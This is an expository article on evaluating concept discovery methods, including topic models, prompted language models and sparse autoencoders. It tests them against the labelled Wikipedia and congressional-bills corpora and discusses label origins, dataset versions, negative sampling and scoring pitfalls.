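# Testing concept discovery in language models with labelled Wikipedia articles and congressional bills

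## What concept discovery is and how labelled documents test it

Concept discovery means finding the concepts in a collection of texts, or those represented inside a language model, without a list of concepts to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that a text may or may not have, and they describe each one in ordinary words, such as "the headline is about cats" or "the speech criticises Congress for inaction". A discovery method takes documents, or the numbers that a model computes from them, and produces a set of concepts, usually along with which documents each concept fits. Social scientists use such methods on collections too large to read. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use them to find out what a language model represents.

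Researchers often test a concept discovery method on documents that people have already sorted into categories. They hide the categories and check whether the method recovers them. The two most common collections are Wiki, with about 14,000 Wikipedia articles, and Bills, with about 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. Both have human topic labels that range from broad to narrow.

### Three kinds of method

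A topic model groups documents or words into topics without using labels. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, 2003), every document is a mixture of topics and every topic is a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. The algorithm infers these mixtures and probabilities from which words appear together. It outputs a ranked word list for each topic and topic proportions for each document. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a topic headed by the words "artist, museum, exhibition", which a human analyst might well label as art.

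BERTopic, a newer topic model, works from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings with 1,536 numbers per text. BERTopic clusters documents with similar embeddings and summarises each cluster by its typical words, so somebody still has to work out what idea the documents in each cluster share.

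Prompted language models take over that last job. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, ran BERTopic on a set of misogynistic social media posts and got topics such as "women, power, female". Their system, LLooM, returned concepts such as "Criticism of traditional gender roles", each with a written criterion for deciding whether a post qualifies. LLooM has a language model condense the documents into short excerpts, groups similar excerpts, and asks the model what each group has in common. It then asks the model whether each document meets the resulting criterion, and can repeat the process on the concepts to produce more general ones. A cruder method puts as many documents as will fit into a single prompt and asks for concepts directly.

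The remaining kind of method examines a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The model produces a vector of activations at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Examining these numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known answer to this problem. An SAE is a network that rewrites a vector of activations, or an embedding, as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the input vector x into a list z, often much longer than x, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder then adds up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry to produce x̂, an approximation of x. A common version learns by minimising

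‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term and simply keep the k largest entries. The motivation is that a large collection spans a great many ideas while any one passage contains only a few.

A feature is one entry of that dictionary, or any other single direction in a model's representation that may correspond to a concept. Features don't come with names, so researchers name one by showing a language model some texts where the feature is strong and some where it is weak, and asking what the strong ones share. They can check the answer by having a language model mark more texts for the proposed concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values.

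### The missing answer key

Nobody has the true list of concepts in a collection or a model, so nobody can simply mark a method's output right or wrong. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to rely on proxies. Two standard proxies are how faithfully an SAE reconstructs its input and how few features it needs to do so, but they can mislead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE of unlimited size with one active feature at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, because it would only need a separate entry for every activation vector. A feature also doesn't have to mean anything to a person. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction can stand out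 statistically without matching any idea that people would recognise as coherent, and that it may not match the topics of a given corpus either.

Topic modelling had the same problem earlier. Developers first judged topic models by how well they predicted unseen text, until Jonathan Chang and colleagues found in 2009 that better prediction went with topics that people found less coherent. Researchers then moved to automated coherence scores, which are based on how often a topic's top words occur together. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues reported that these scores exaggerate the differences between newer models compared with human judgement.

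Chanin tests SAE benchmarks on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so a program can compute exactly how much an SAE has recovered. But those features are random directions with no meaning in words, so they can't be used to test whether a method finds or names ideas that people have. Labelled documents provide real text and categories that people use, but the labels are incomplete. They record one way of dividing up the documents, and a method may find something real that no labeller wrote down.

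### The test on a small example

Among the narrowest labels in Wiki is one for *The Simpsons*, filed under television, which in turn sits under media and drama. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 Wikipedia articles, of which 40 are about *Simpsons* episodes and carry that label. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.)

The researcher first removes the labels, then runs the method on the text to get, say, 20 concepts. A topic model might produce a group whose top words are "homer, bart, episode". A prompted language model might propose "is about an animated television comedy". An SAE might have a feature that activates strongly on many articles about such shows, and a language model then names that feature.

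The researcher then matches the discovered concepts to the reference categories, which are the human-assigned categories that the method is supposed to recover. A common approach is to pair each category with the concept that agrees with it best, using each concept at most once so that one vague concept cannot be matched to several categories.

The last step is to score the method. Suppose the *Simpsons* category contains 40 articles about episodes of the show, and the concept paired with it applies to 50 articles, including 38 of those 40. The method has then found 38 of the 40 articles in the category, and 38 of the 50 it flagged are correct. The F1 score combines these two proportions into one number, which the researcher averages over all the categories. If the other 12 flagged articles are about episodes of other cartoons, the concept is sensible but a little broader than the label,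 and the score still drops.

Published versions of the test differ from this outline in important ways. Movva and colleagues reveal part of the labelling by merging the most frequent narrow categories, five in the basic version, into a single yes-or-no label. Their method receives this label for each document and the number of concepts to return, and must work out the separate categories. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests one passage at a time and does not require grouping documents. A method receives the average of a model's activations over the passage and must list five concepts, which a language model then compares with the human labels for that passage.

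### Discovery and detection

Concept detection is deciding whether a concept named in advance is present in a text or a representation. For example, a detection method might check whether a text mentions dogs. Peng and colleagues distinguish this from concept discovery, where the concept is an output rather than an input. A discovered concept need not be new to anyone. A researcher may know what surprise is but not know, before running the method, that it predicts which headlines people click.

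A feature can help discover a concept even if it detects that concept poorly. For example, an SAE feature that fired on only two thirds of the *Simpsons* articles would be a poor detector, but those articles might be enough for a language model to come up with the name "*Simpsons* episode". A language model could then check every article against that name directly, without the feature. Peng and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that SAEs' weak results in detection tests do not count against them as discovery tools. They grant that this will not persuade someone who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts.

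Discovery tests often include a detection step. Movva and colleagues, for example, have a language model mark where a named concept applies in held-out documents, then score the concept by comparing those marks with the labels. Any mistakes the model makes can lower the discovery method's score. Tests that separate discovery from detection are easier to interpret. Balasubramanian and Feizi use Wiki and Bills only for discovery, and measure detection on a different benchmark that supplies the concepts by name.

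### What a good score could mean

A high score on Wiki or Bills might support any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One claim is that the method grouped the documents as people group them. Testing this claim doesn't require naming the topics. If every article in a topic has the same human label, the topic fits the human category regardless of which words rank highest in it. Hoyle and colleagues evaluate topic models this way.

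Another is that the method named the concept correctly. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, measure naming separately from grouping. On DBPedia, another labelled collection, their method produced the concept "sports" where the reference was "athlete". The two picked out almost the same documents (F1 of 0.98), but the names received only half the maximum similarity score because a sport is not an athlete. Names can also match when the documents differ. Lam and colleagues count a label as covered when a language model judges that some generated concept has the same meaning, without checking which documents the concept applies to. They warn that a language model trained on Wikipedia's categories might score well on such a measure partly by recalling them.

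The most ambitious claim is that a model itself represents the concept. An LDA topic cannot support this claim, because LDA only counts words and involves no language model. LLooM's concepts cannot support it either, because they describe the documents, and LLooM uses its language model only to read them. An SAE trained on embeddings provides some evidence about the embedding model. A method that works from a language model's activations provides evidence about that language model, provided the method has no access to the text. Balasubramanian and Feizi enforce this condition by giving their system the activations of the test passage but never its words. Recovering "*Simpsons* episode" from activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding the concept's direction to the activations while the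 model writes and checking whether the text changes accordingly.

### How the practice developed

Some researchers compared topics with human labels before Wiki and Bills were used together, but this was uncommon. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed 35 papers proposing new neural topic models in 2022 and found that six made the comparison. They argued that it should be standard, because researchers outside computer science mostly use topic models to automate content analysis, in which human readers draft a set of categories and then check that they apply them consistently. On this view, a topic model's categories should agree with those of human readers. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) used the two collections to test a prompted language model, and Lam and colleagues reused them for concept induction in 2024. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues included both among five collections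 for testing concepts written as short descriptions. In February 2025, *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* described Bills as widely used in topic modelling, and in the same year Movva and colleagues used the collections to test SAEs as a way of generating hypotheses about text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer plain-language questions about activation vectors. In July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared such an oracle with an SAE and with their own system, HARP, a language-model agent with a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the snippet of text around it. HARP looks up the stored activations most similar to the one under study, guesses a theme from their snippets, subtracts that theme from the activation, and searches again with what remains.

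## The Wikipedia and congressional bills corpora and their labels

The Wiki articles come from a dataset for training language models, and the Bills summaries come from a website that tracks legislation. Volunteer editors sorted the articles by subject, while trained coders working for a political science project classified the bills. Hoyle and colleagues used both corpora in their 2022 comparison of topic models, and later researchers have reduced them in different ways.

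### Wiki

Stephen Merity and colleagues released WikiText in 2016 for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word from the words before it. That task needs long stretches of well-written prose but no labels, because the right answer is already in the text. WikiText therefore drew on articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "good" or "featured". A volunteer reviewer has checked each good article against standards such as clear writing and reliable sourcing. Featured is a higher rating with a stricter review.

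According to Movva and colleagues, the category labels come from Wikipedia's editors, not from WikiText. The editors label each article at three levels, from broad to narrow, such as "Media and Drama", "Television" and "The Simpsons Episodes". *TopicGPT* reports 15 labels at the broadest level, 45 at the middle and 279 at the narrowest, so a middle-level category has about six subcategories on average.

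Hoyle and colleagues don't describe how they joined these labels to the WikiText articles, but they left out featured articles because those have "an incompatible labeling scheme". This suggests that the labels come from the lists on which editors file good articles by subject, since featured articles have a separate list with its own headings. The labels are unlikely to be the ordinary categories at the foot of every Wikipedia page, because good and featured articles both have those. If so, featured articles were left out because they had no place in the hierarchy, not because of their quality.

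The interests of Wikipedia's contributors shape which articles remain in Wiki, so the corpus is a poor guide to Wikipedia as a whole. The Simpsons Episodes is a subcategory only because volunteers brought the articles on many individual episodes up to the required standard. Other narrow labels cover episodes of *30 Rock*, lighthouses, bridges, roads in the northeastern United States, and battles since 1800.

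No figure has been published for how consistently editors apply the Wiki labels. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, the Wiki categories did not come from a traditional content analysis, in which the labellers would have measured their agreement and revised the definitions if it was too low. The lack of a measurement probably matters little for many subcategories, since two people would rarely disagree about whether an article describes a *Simpsons* episode. It could matter more for a castle known mainly for a siege, which an editor might reasonably file under architecture or warfare.

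### Bills

The text and labels in Bills come from different sources. Hoyle and colleagues took the text from GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation in the US Congress. The text consists of summaries of bills from the 110th to the 114th Congress (January 2007 to January 2017). A summary can be a single sentence, such as one that *TopicGPT* reproduces for a bill amending the US tariff schedule "to suspend temporarily the duty on mixtures containing Fluopyram", a fungicide.

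The labels for the bills come from the Congressional Bills Project, a database created by the political scientists E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson. Its download file contains a numerical code for each label and a web link to each bill, but not the bill's text, so anyone who wants labelled text has to match the codes to the text. This separation makes it less likely that a language model was trained on summaries paired with their labels.

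*Improving the TENOR of Labeling* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained coders give each bill a primary and a secondary topic, following a detailed codebook. The coders learn the scheme from the previous version of the dataset, which helps to keep the labels consistent over the decades but may also preserve old coding habits. The codebook belongs to the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of researchers who classify government documents by policy area. The codebook's first level has areas such as Health and Education. Health has subtopics such as Health Insurance, Mental Health and Cognitive Capacities, and Children and Prenatal Care.

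"Secondary topic" most likely means a subtopic within the primary topic rather than a second subject of the bill. *TopicGPT* describes documents and labels as matching one-to-one, and for this test it prompts the language model to assign a single topic to each document. A bill that touches several policy areas therefore counts under only one.

The Saving Essential American Sailors Act shows how hard that choice can be. It would restore a rule that 25% of certain agricultural exports must travel on American commercial ships, with the Secretary of Transportation covering the extra freight costs. *TopicGPT* uses this bill as a worked example in its prompts and labels it as agriculture, though trade or transport would be just as easy to defend.

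Li and colleagues report that coders agree on 95% of primary topics and 75% of secondary ones. These figures don't seem to be corrected for chance agreement. A correction would change little, because two people guessing among 21 equally common topics would agree only about 5% of the time.

The two figures also suggest that most disagreements are between subtopics of the same topic, such as two kinds of health bill. If both figures cover all the bills, and coders who choose the same subtopic always choose the same topic, then out of every 100 bills, the coders agree completely on 75, agree on only the topic for 20, and disagree on the topic for 5. Even a careful reader would often fail to reproduce the subtopic labels, which limits how well any method can be expected to do.

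Li and colleagues give these percentages for a dataset of more than 400,000 bills from 1947 to 2009. Bills covers ten years starting in January 2007, so the two datasets overlap for only its first two or three years, and the labels for the remaining years must come from a later release. Agreement in those remaining years may well be similar if the coders kept the same codebook and training, but the reported figures don't cover them.

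### The versions in use

The table lists the main versions of the two corpora. Where a study uses labels at several levels, the counts are listed from broad to narrow. LLooM is the concept induction system described earlier.

| Version | Wiki articles | Wiki labels | Bills | Bills labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyle and colleagues | about 14,000 | 45 and 279 | about 32,000 | 21 and 114 |
| *TopicGPT* | 14,290 | 15, 45 and 279 | 32,661 | 21 and 114 |
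| LLooM | 14,290 | 15 | 32,661 | 28 |
| Movva and colleagues | 11,979 | 69 | 20,834 | 70 |
| *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* | not used | not used | 16,242 | broad and narrow |

The first two rows appear to describe the same collections, but their terms differ. Hoyle and colleagues report only the lower two of Wiki's three levels, so "high-level" means 45 categories in their paper and 15 in *TopicGPT*. The LLooM document counts match those in *TopicGPT*, but LLooM has 28 broad bill topics instead of 21, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

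A study may also score far fewer documents than these totals. *TopicGPT* generated its topics from 1,100 articles and 1,000 bills, then scored them on a separate 8,024 articles and 15,242 bills. The LLooM test used random samples of 205 articles and 213 bills, spread across the topics, so that the documents would fit into a competing method's GPT-4 prompt. With 28 topics, that is seven or eight bills per topic.

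*Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* reused the *TopicGPT* subset of Bills, so its total of 16,242 bills is the sum of the 1,000 used for generating topics and the 15,242 used for testing. To get more training data, the researchers moved about half of the test bills into the training set, leaving 8,981 bills for training and 7,261 for evaluation.

Movva and colleagues changed the collections the most. They started from the version distributed with *TopicGPT* and removed duplicate articles and every Wiki subcategory with fewer than 100 articles. This left 69 of the 279 subcategories but 11,979 of the 14,290 articles, so the 210 removed subcategories held at most 2,311 articles, or about 11 each. Most of Wiki's subcategories are tiny, and testing a method on the filtered version doesn't show whether it can find them.

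They removed a larger share of Bills, dropping 11,827 of the 32,661 bills (36%). They filtered out duplicates, subtopics with fewer than 100 bills, bills with no subtopic, and very short texts, which they suspected were transcription errors. At most 4,356 of the dropped bills were in rare subtopics, because the number of subtopics fell by 44 and each rare subtopic had at most 99 bills. At least 7,471 must therefore have been duplicates, too short or without a subtopic. Duplicates are common in Congress because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, or reintroduce it after an earlier attempt fails.

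Movva and colleagues also report two totals for Bills, 21,149 in the main text and 20,834 in the appendix. In the appendix, they report that the five largest subtopics hold 5,038 bills, or 24.2% of the total. That percentage matches a total of 20,834, while a total of 21,149 would make it 23.8%.

Hoyle and colleagues divided the labels in another way, to test how well topic models handle narrow subjects absent from their training data. Their training and held-out sets both contain every high-level category, but each narrow category appears in only one set. For example, articles about *30 Rock* episodes are in the training set, while those about *Simpsons* episodes are in the held-out set. A Wiki score from their paper may therefore refer to either group of narrow categories.

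These differences are large enough to make comparing scores across versions misleading. Hoyle and colleagues and *TopicGPT* both ran LDA with the MALLET software, using 25 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words. One of their measures was the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of documents belongs together. It is near 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

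On Wiki, LDA scored 0.48 against the 15 broad labels in *TopicGPT* but 0.23 against the narrow labels in Hoyle and colleagues. The studies also differed in their documents and some of their settings, but much of the gap is expected because 25 topics cannot reproduce hundreds of categories. On Bills, the corresponding scores were almost the same, at 0.32 and 0.30, so no simple adjustment would convert a score on broad labels into a score on narrow ones.

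Removing small categories can also change a score even when the method stays the same. In an average that weights categories equally, a subcategory with 11 articles counts as much as one with 350. The version with 69 subcategories has no such small groups, so an average over it doesn't measure how well the method finds rare concepts. The safest comparisons are between methods that the same study ran on the same documents and labels.

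Studies can share a source of labels but use different text. The bill texts that Li and colleagues print are mostly one-sentence statements of purpose, such as a proposal to raise personal income tax exemptions from $600 to $750, while many GovTrack summaries go through a bill's provisions one by one. Li and colleagues also removed texts shorter than 30 tokens and bills on subjects that were sensitive or unfamiliar to the general public, because they were recruiting ordinary people to label them.

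### Long articles and short summaries

*TopicGPT* reports an average length of 3,412 tokens for Wiki articles and 261 for bill summaries. Wiki has fewer than half as many documents as Bills but almost six times as much text. Running the *TopicGPT* system cost an estimated $155 on Wiki and $88 on Bills, a gap due mainly to document length.

Length also affects how much of each document a method uses. *TopicGPT* shortened documents that were too long for its language models, one of which accepted only 4,096 tokens at a time. Movva and colleagues cut texts to 256 words when they asked a language model to name a feature. That covers all of a typical bill summary but only about a tenth of a typical article. The cut may do little harm if it keeps the opening, because Wikipedia articles usually state their subject in the first sentence. However, concepts that appear only later in the article would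 be harder to notice.

A long article also contains many concepts besides its label. An article about a television episode might describe the plot, the production and what critics thought of it. A method could correctly discover the concept "discusses critical reception", which would also fit articles about albums and video games. No Wiki subcategory corresponds to that concept, so the method would get no credit for it.

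Bill summaries have less room for side subjects, but much of their wording is formulaic. They often begin with the name of an act and continue with verbs such as "amends", "requires" and "revises", which recur in every policy area. In the Fluopyram example, the only clues to the subject are the words about tariffs and duties, and another bill might be identical except for the name of the chemical. A method could easily group bills by their general style rather than their subject.

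Many of Wiki's narrow labels stand for a particular thing or type of thing, such as one television series or lighthouses. Names and specialised words often identify the articles with these labels. An article about a *Simpsons* episode, for example, will almost certainly mention Homer or Bart. The labels in Bills stand for policy areas, which have less clear boundaries. A bill that offers a tax credit for buying health insurance would use the vocabulary of both Tax Code and Health Insurance.

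Some Wiki labels are also hard to recover because their boundaries depend on how editors divided up their lists. Movva and colleagues' method returned a concept about historical battles in general when the label covered only battles since 1800, and one about New York highways when the label covered roads across the Northeast. Both concepts describe real groups of articles, but neither matches its label exactly.

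The largest categories are also much larger in Bills. In the filtered versions, the five largest Wiki subcategories contain 1,771 articles, an average of about 354 each. The five largest Bills subtopics, which include Tax Code, average about 1,008 bills each, while the other 65 average 243.

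## Choosing the positive and negative documents

To turn a labelled corpus into a test, a researcher has to decide which documents are examples of a category and which are counterexamples. The examples, or positives, are documents labelled with the reference category or with any one of a chosen set of categories, and the negatives are documents without such a label. The same method can score almost perfectly with one set of negatives and do no better than guessing with another.

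### Building Wiki-5, Wiki-15 and Bills-5

Movva and colleagues built three tests for their method, HypotheSAEs, which uses an SAE to propose descriptions of how one group of texts differs from another. They started from corpora already filtered to remove duplicates and small subcategories. For Wiki-5, they labelled articles in the five largest subcategories 1 and all other articles 0. They built Wiki-15 the same way from the 15 largest subcategories, and Bills-5 from the five largest subtopics of bills.

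They then reserved 2,000 documents for validation, which they used to choose the size of the SAE, and another 2,000 for the final test. That left 7,979 articles or 16,834 bills for training.

| Test | Documents | Positives | Share of positives | Average per category | Average per category in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5 | 11,979 | 1,771 | 14.8% | 354 | 59 |
| Wiki-15 | 11,979 | 4,190 | 35.0% | 279 | 47 |
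| Bills-5 | 20,834 | 5,038 | 24.2% | 1,008 | 97 |

The last column shows what a random split would give on average. The five categories in Wiki-5, each with a different parent category, are *Simpsons* episodes, Atlantic tropical cyclones, battles and other conflicts since 1800, roads in the northeastern United States, and people and groups in music.

### Merging several categories into one label

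Movva and colleagues merged several categories into one label to imitate research problems with several separate answers. For example, people might click on one headline because it is surprising and another because it mentions a video, and a researcher who records only the clicks would want to find both reasons.

The merged label marks an article about a hurricane and one about a *Simpsons* episode as positive without identifying their subjects. No ordinary description fits all five subjects and nothing else, so a method has to find each one separately. It also has to avoid duplicates, because it may return only as many concepts as there are categories. On Wiki-5, BERTopic returned overlapping concepts about state highways and none about battles.

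A researcher could instead run five tests, each with one category as the target. Each test would be easier because all the positives would share a subject. Ten positives from a *Simpsons* test would all be about *Simpsons* episodes, and a language model would almost certainly identify that subject. Ten random positives from Wiki-5 would include about two articles from each category.

Even a merged label gives a method more help than it would have in pure discovery, because the method can ignore anything that is equally common among positives and negatives, such as the general style of Wikipedia. A topic model that runs without labels has to account for everything in the collection. Movva and colleagues gave the merged label to all the methods they compared, so the comparison is fair, but the scores don't show how well the methods would do without it.

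### How the negatives decide what a test measures

Suppose an SAE feature activates equally strongly on every article about a road, anywhere in the world, and never on anything else. A researcher wants to know whether it detects the category of roads in the northeastern United States. The test set has 50 articles from that category and 950 random negatives, 20 of which are about roads elsewhere. (These numbers are invented.)

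The researcher scores the feature with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Each positive beats 930 of the negatives and ties with the other 20, so the AUROC is

(930 + ½ × 20) / 950 ≈ 0.99

The researcher then replaces all the negatives with articles about roads in other regions. Every comparison is now a tie, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. The feature detects roads well but contains no information about which region a road is in. The first test missed this because the random negatives hardly tested for region.

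For a subcategory about roads in one place, articles about roads elsewhere are sibling negatives, which come from other subcategories of the same parent category. Random samples usually contain few siblings. If all the subcategories in the full corpora were the same size, siblings would make up about 2% of the random negatives for a Wiki subcategory and 4% for a Bills subtopic. A method might therefore score well against random negatives by finding only the parent category.

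Some categories have many more siblings than this. For the Atlantic tropical cyclones in Wiki-5, HypotheSAEs returned the concept "is about hurricanes or tropical storms". A language model judged that the concept and the category matched in meaning, but the F1 score was only 0.52. If the concept applied to every article in the category, then only 35% of the articles it applied to were in the category. Most of the others were probably about storms in other oceans. They were in the test because Movva and colleagues kept all the other large subcategories as negatives.

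Sibling negatives can also miss errors. A feature that responds to place names in New York and Vermont would separate northeastern roads from other roads, but it would also activate on an article about a Vermont railway station. To catch this mistake, a researcher needs negatives about other subjects in the same region. A good set of negatives varies each part of the category's definition in turn.

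Balasubramanian and Feizi used AxBench, a benchmark for detecting named concepts, to measure the effect of harder negatives. For each of ten concepts, they used 36 positives, 36 random negatives and between two and eight hard negatives, which stay close to the topic but avoid the concept. If the concept is references to JSON, a data format, a hard negative might be code that handles data without mentioning JSON.

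With all the negatives included, the paper's system, HARP, had an average AUROC of 0.892 and the activation oracle had 0.877. With only the hard negatives, HARP fell to 0.856 and the oracle to 0.756, widening the gap between them from 0.015 to 0.10. The SAE had the lowest score in both cases but barely changed, going from 0.704 to 0.693. Each concept had so few hard negatives that one or two unusual texts could shift these results noticeably. Still, the oracle's drop suggests that it relied partly on the general topic of the text.

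The discovery test on 200-document subsets of Wiki and Bills has no negative documents, because it compares a method's concepts for a passage only with that passage's own labels. If a method lists "roads" for an article about a Vermont highway, the test doesn't check whether the method would also list it for an article about a motorway in Spain. Any penalty for being too general depends on the language model's judgement.

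### The examples used to name a feature

Some discovery methods also choose positives and negatives internally. To name an SAE feature, Movva and colleagues contrast ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. The weakly activating texts are probably related to the strongly activating ones, so they work somewhat like sibling negatives.

A more common approach contrasts the texts where the feature is strongest with random texts. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches in how well the names fitted the features. But the common approach tended to produce narrower names, which they attribute to the positives, since the very strongest examples often share a detail that the feature's other examples lack.

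This also happened on Wiki. When they took the positives from the top tenth of a feature's active texts, they got names such as "articles about Napoleon" for features that responded to European leaders more generally. To make the names about as broad as the labels, they drew from the top fifth instead. On Bills, they drew from the top half. They acknowledge that the right breadth is a judgement call that depends on the researcher's needs. But in a test against hidden labels, this adjustment uses some knowledge of the answers. A researcher with an unlabelled collection wouldn't know how broad its categories were supposed to be.

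### Other ways to select documents

A common alternative to a merged label is to test each category against all the rest. In the filtered corpora, this would give 69 tests for Wiki and 70 for Bills, with positives making up about 1.4% of the documents on average. Such a low share strongly affects some scores, as the section on class imbalance explains. Hoyle et al. and *TopicGPT* do something similar when they compare a complete grouping of the documents with the labels, because a document placed in the wrong group lowers the method's score whichever category it came from.

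Testing a category against only its siblings is less common, and none of the Wiki and Bills studies discussed here does it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) includes an example from concept detection among its 113 yes-or-no tasks for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The task is to separate basketball players from other athletes, given only their names. A feature for athletes in general would be useless here, but it would do well if the negatives were politicians' names.

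A researcher can also use equal numbers of positives and negatives. Kantamneni and colleagues used balanced classes as their standard condition, then varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% and kept the same share in the test set. Lam and colleagues used a balanced design to check whether their system, LLooM, applied its concepts as people would. For each concept, they aimed for 50 documents that LLooM had marked as matching and 50 that it had not, then compared the marks with human judgements. When a concept had fewer than 50 matches, they added negatives to make up the difference.

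Balancing the positive and negative documents is practical when people have to read every one, because a random sample of 100 might contain only one or two examples of a rare concept. But it also makes false alarms look less serious. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of negatives, it makes one mistake among 50 negatives but about 200 among 10,000.

Sampling affects which categories a method can find. For their discovery test, Lam and colleagues sampled their 205 articles and 213 bills topic by topic instead of from the whole collection. They don't report how many documents came from each topic. If every topic contributed equally, a topic with 1% of all bills would make up almost 4% of the sample, and a method would find it more easily than in the full collection.

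A uniform random sample keeps the original proportions but can miss small categories. *TopicGPT* generated topics from a random sample of 1,100 of the 14,290 Wiki articles. A subcategory with 11 articles, about the average size of those that Movva and colleagues later removed, had a 41% chance of not appearing in that sample. This risk is much smaller for broad labels. Zhong and colleagues sampled 2,048 documents from each corpus and used 15 Wiki topics and 21 Bills topics, so the average topic had about 137 articles or 98 bills.

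Zhong and colleagues scored their concepts on the same documents they used to find them. This matters less than it would for an ordinary classifier, because their clustering method doesn't use the labels and so cannot memorise them. HypotheSAEs uses a merged label during training, so it needs a separate test set.

A random split puts articles from every large subcategory in both the training and held-out sets. Hoyle and colleagues instead held some subcategories out of training, because newer topic models seemed to produce overly narrow topics. One such topic was about the artists Agnes Martin and Sol LeWitt, where an older model would have a topic about painting and museums.

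Under this split, a topic built on the names of *30 Rock* characters would help little with the held-out *Simpsons* articles, while a topic about television would still help. Hoyle and colleagues found that LDA still aligned better with the labels than the newer models did on the held-out categories. Their design is a good test of whether a broad concept extends to new material, but it isn't suited to testing whether a method can discover the held-out subcategories, because the training documents contain no examples of them.

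### Errors that come with single labels

Each document has only one label at each level, so some negatives discuss the concept. For example, an article about a bridge that carries a New York highway might be in a category for bridges, which would make it a negative for roads even though much of its text could be about the road. A method that marks it as a road article loses points for a reasonable answer.

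*TopicGPT* examined five Wiki articles where its system disagreed with the human labels and found that each could reasonably have more than one topic. One fitted both "Labor" and "Transportation Safety". When the system could assign several topics to each article, its topics included the human label for three of the five. Five articles are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that some apparent errors come from allowing only one topic per article.

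Bills often combine a subject with a way of paying for it. *ProxAnn* (2025), which evaluates topic models with human judgements, describes an LDA topic whose top words include "funds", "fiscal" and "amounts". One of the bills most typical of the topic concerns spending from a harbour maintenance fund, and another concerns yearly appropriations under the Midshipmen Education Certainty Act. A coder could classify the midshipmen bill under education, defence or government spending, and it would then be a negative document for the other two categories.

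People also found this topic hard to define. Their agreement score was −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *ProxAnn* presents the topic as one of the cases with the lowest agreement, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

The coders may also have labelled a bill from less text than the method receives. According to *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020), they choose the primary topic from either the bill's title or a short description. A GovTrack summary can list provisions that the title doesn't mention. If a bill about veterans has a section on mental health, a method could correctly find mental health in the summary even though the label doesn't include it.

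Even a small share of negatives that discuss the concept can greatly lower a method's measured score, because negatives are so numerous. An average Wiki-5 category has 59 positives among the 2,000 test articles. Suppose 2% of the other 1,941 articles, or about 39, also discuss the concept. A method that marks exactly the articles that discuss it would mark 98, but only 59 of those are labelled positive. Its precision would be 60% and its F1 score 0.75.

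Sibling negatives make this worse because labels are least reliable at the boundaries between siblings. According to the figures from Li and colleagues in the previous section, about four out of five disagreements between the coders of bills were over subtopics within the same topic. Using only siblings as negatives gives a stricter test of fine distinctions but also brings in more of the doubtful labels. A low score could then mean that the method missed the distinction or that the coders applied it inconsistently. Reading a sample of the negatives that the method marked as positives would help distinguish these explanations.

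To study wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and left the test labels correct. Their experiment measures how well a probe can learn from bad labels, which is a different problem from scoring a method against them. The errors in Wiki and Bills are also unlikely to be random, since they should be most common among documents that nearly belong to the category.

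Catch-all categories cause another kind of error. The music category in Wiki-5 has the parent "Other music articles" and covers "performers, groups, composers, and other music-related people". Its contents depend partly on which music articles editors have put elsewhere. HypotheSAEs returned "is about a rock band or a musical act", which leaves out many composers and might include articles about a band's albums. This description had an F1 score of 0.39. A short description would fit this category well only if it repeated the editors' list of contents.

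### Why frequent categories are easier

All three tests by Movva and colleagues use only the largest categories, because smaller ones would have too few articles in the test set. In a test set of 2,000, a subcategory with 100 articles would have about 17, and one with 11 articles would have only one or two, so a single mistake could halve its recall.

But large categories are also easier to discover. Categories in Wiki-5 average 354 articles, compared with 174 across the 69 subcategories in the filtered corpus and 51 across all 279 in the original. A method has more examples of a large category to work with, and an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error more by using a feature for a common theme than for a rare one. The SAE that Movva and colleagues selected for Wiki-5 had only 32 features, too few for each of the 69 subcategories to have its own, but for this test it needed to capture only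 the five largest.

The results for HypotheSAEs fit this explanation, with the average F1 score falling from 0.58 on Wiki-5 to 0.47 on Wiki-15. The drop may not be due to category size alone, because Wiki-15 also requires the method to find three times as many concepts.

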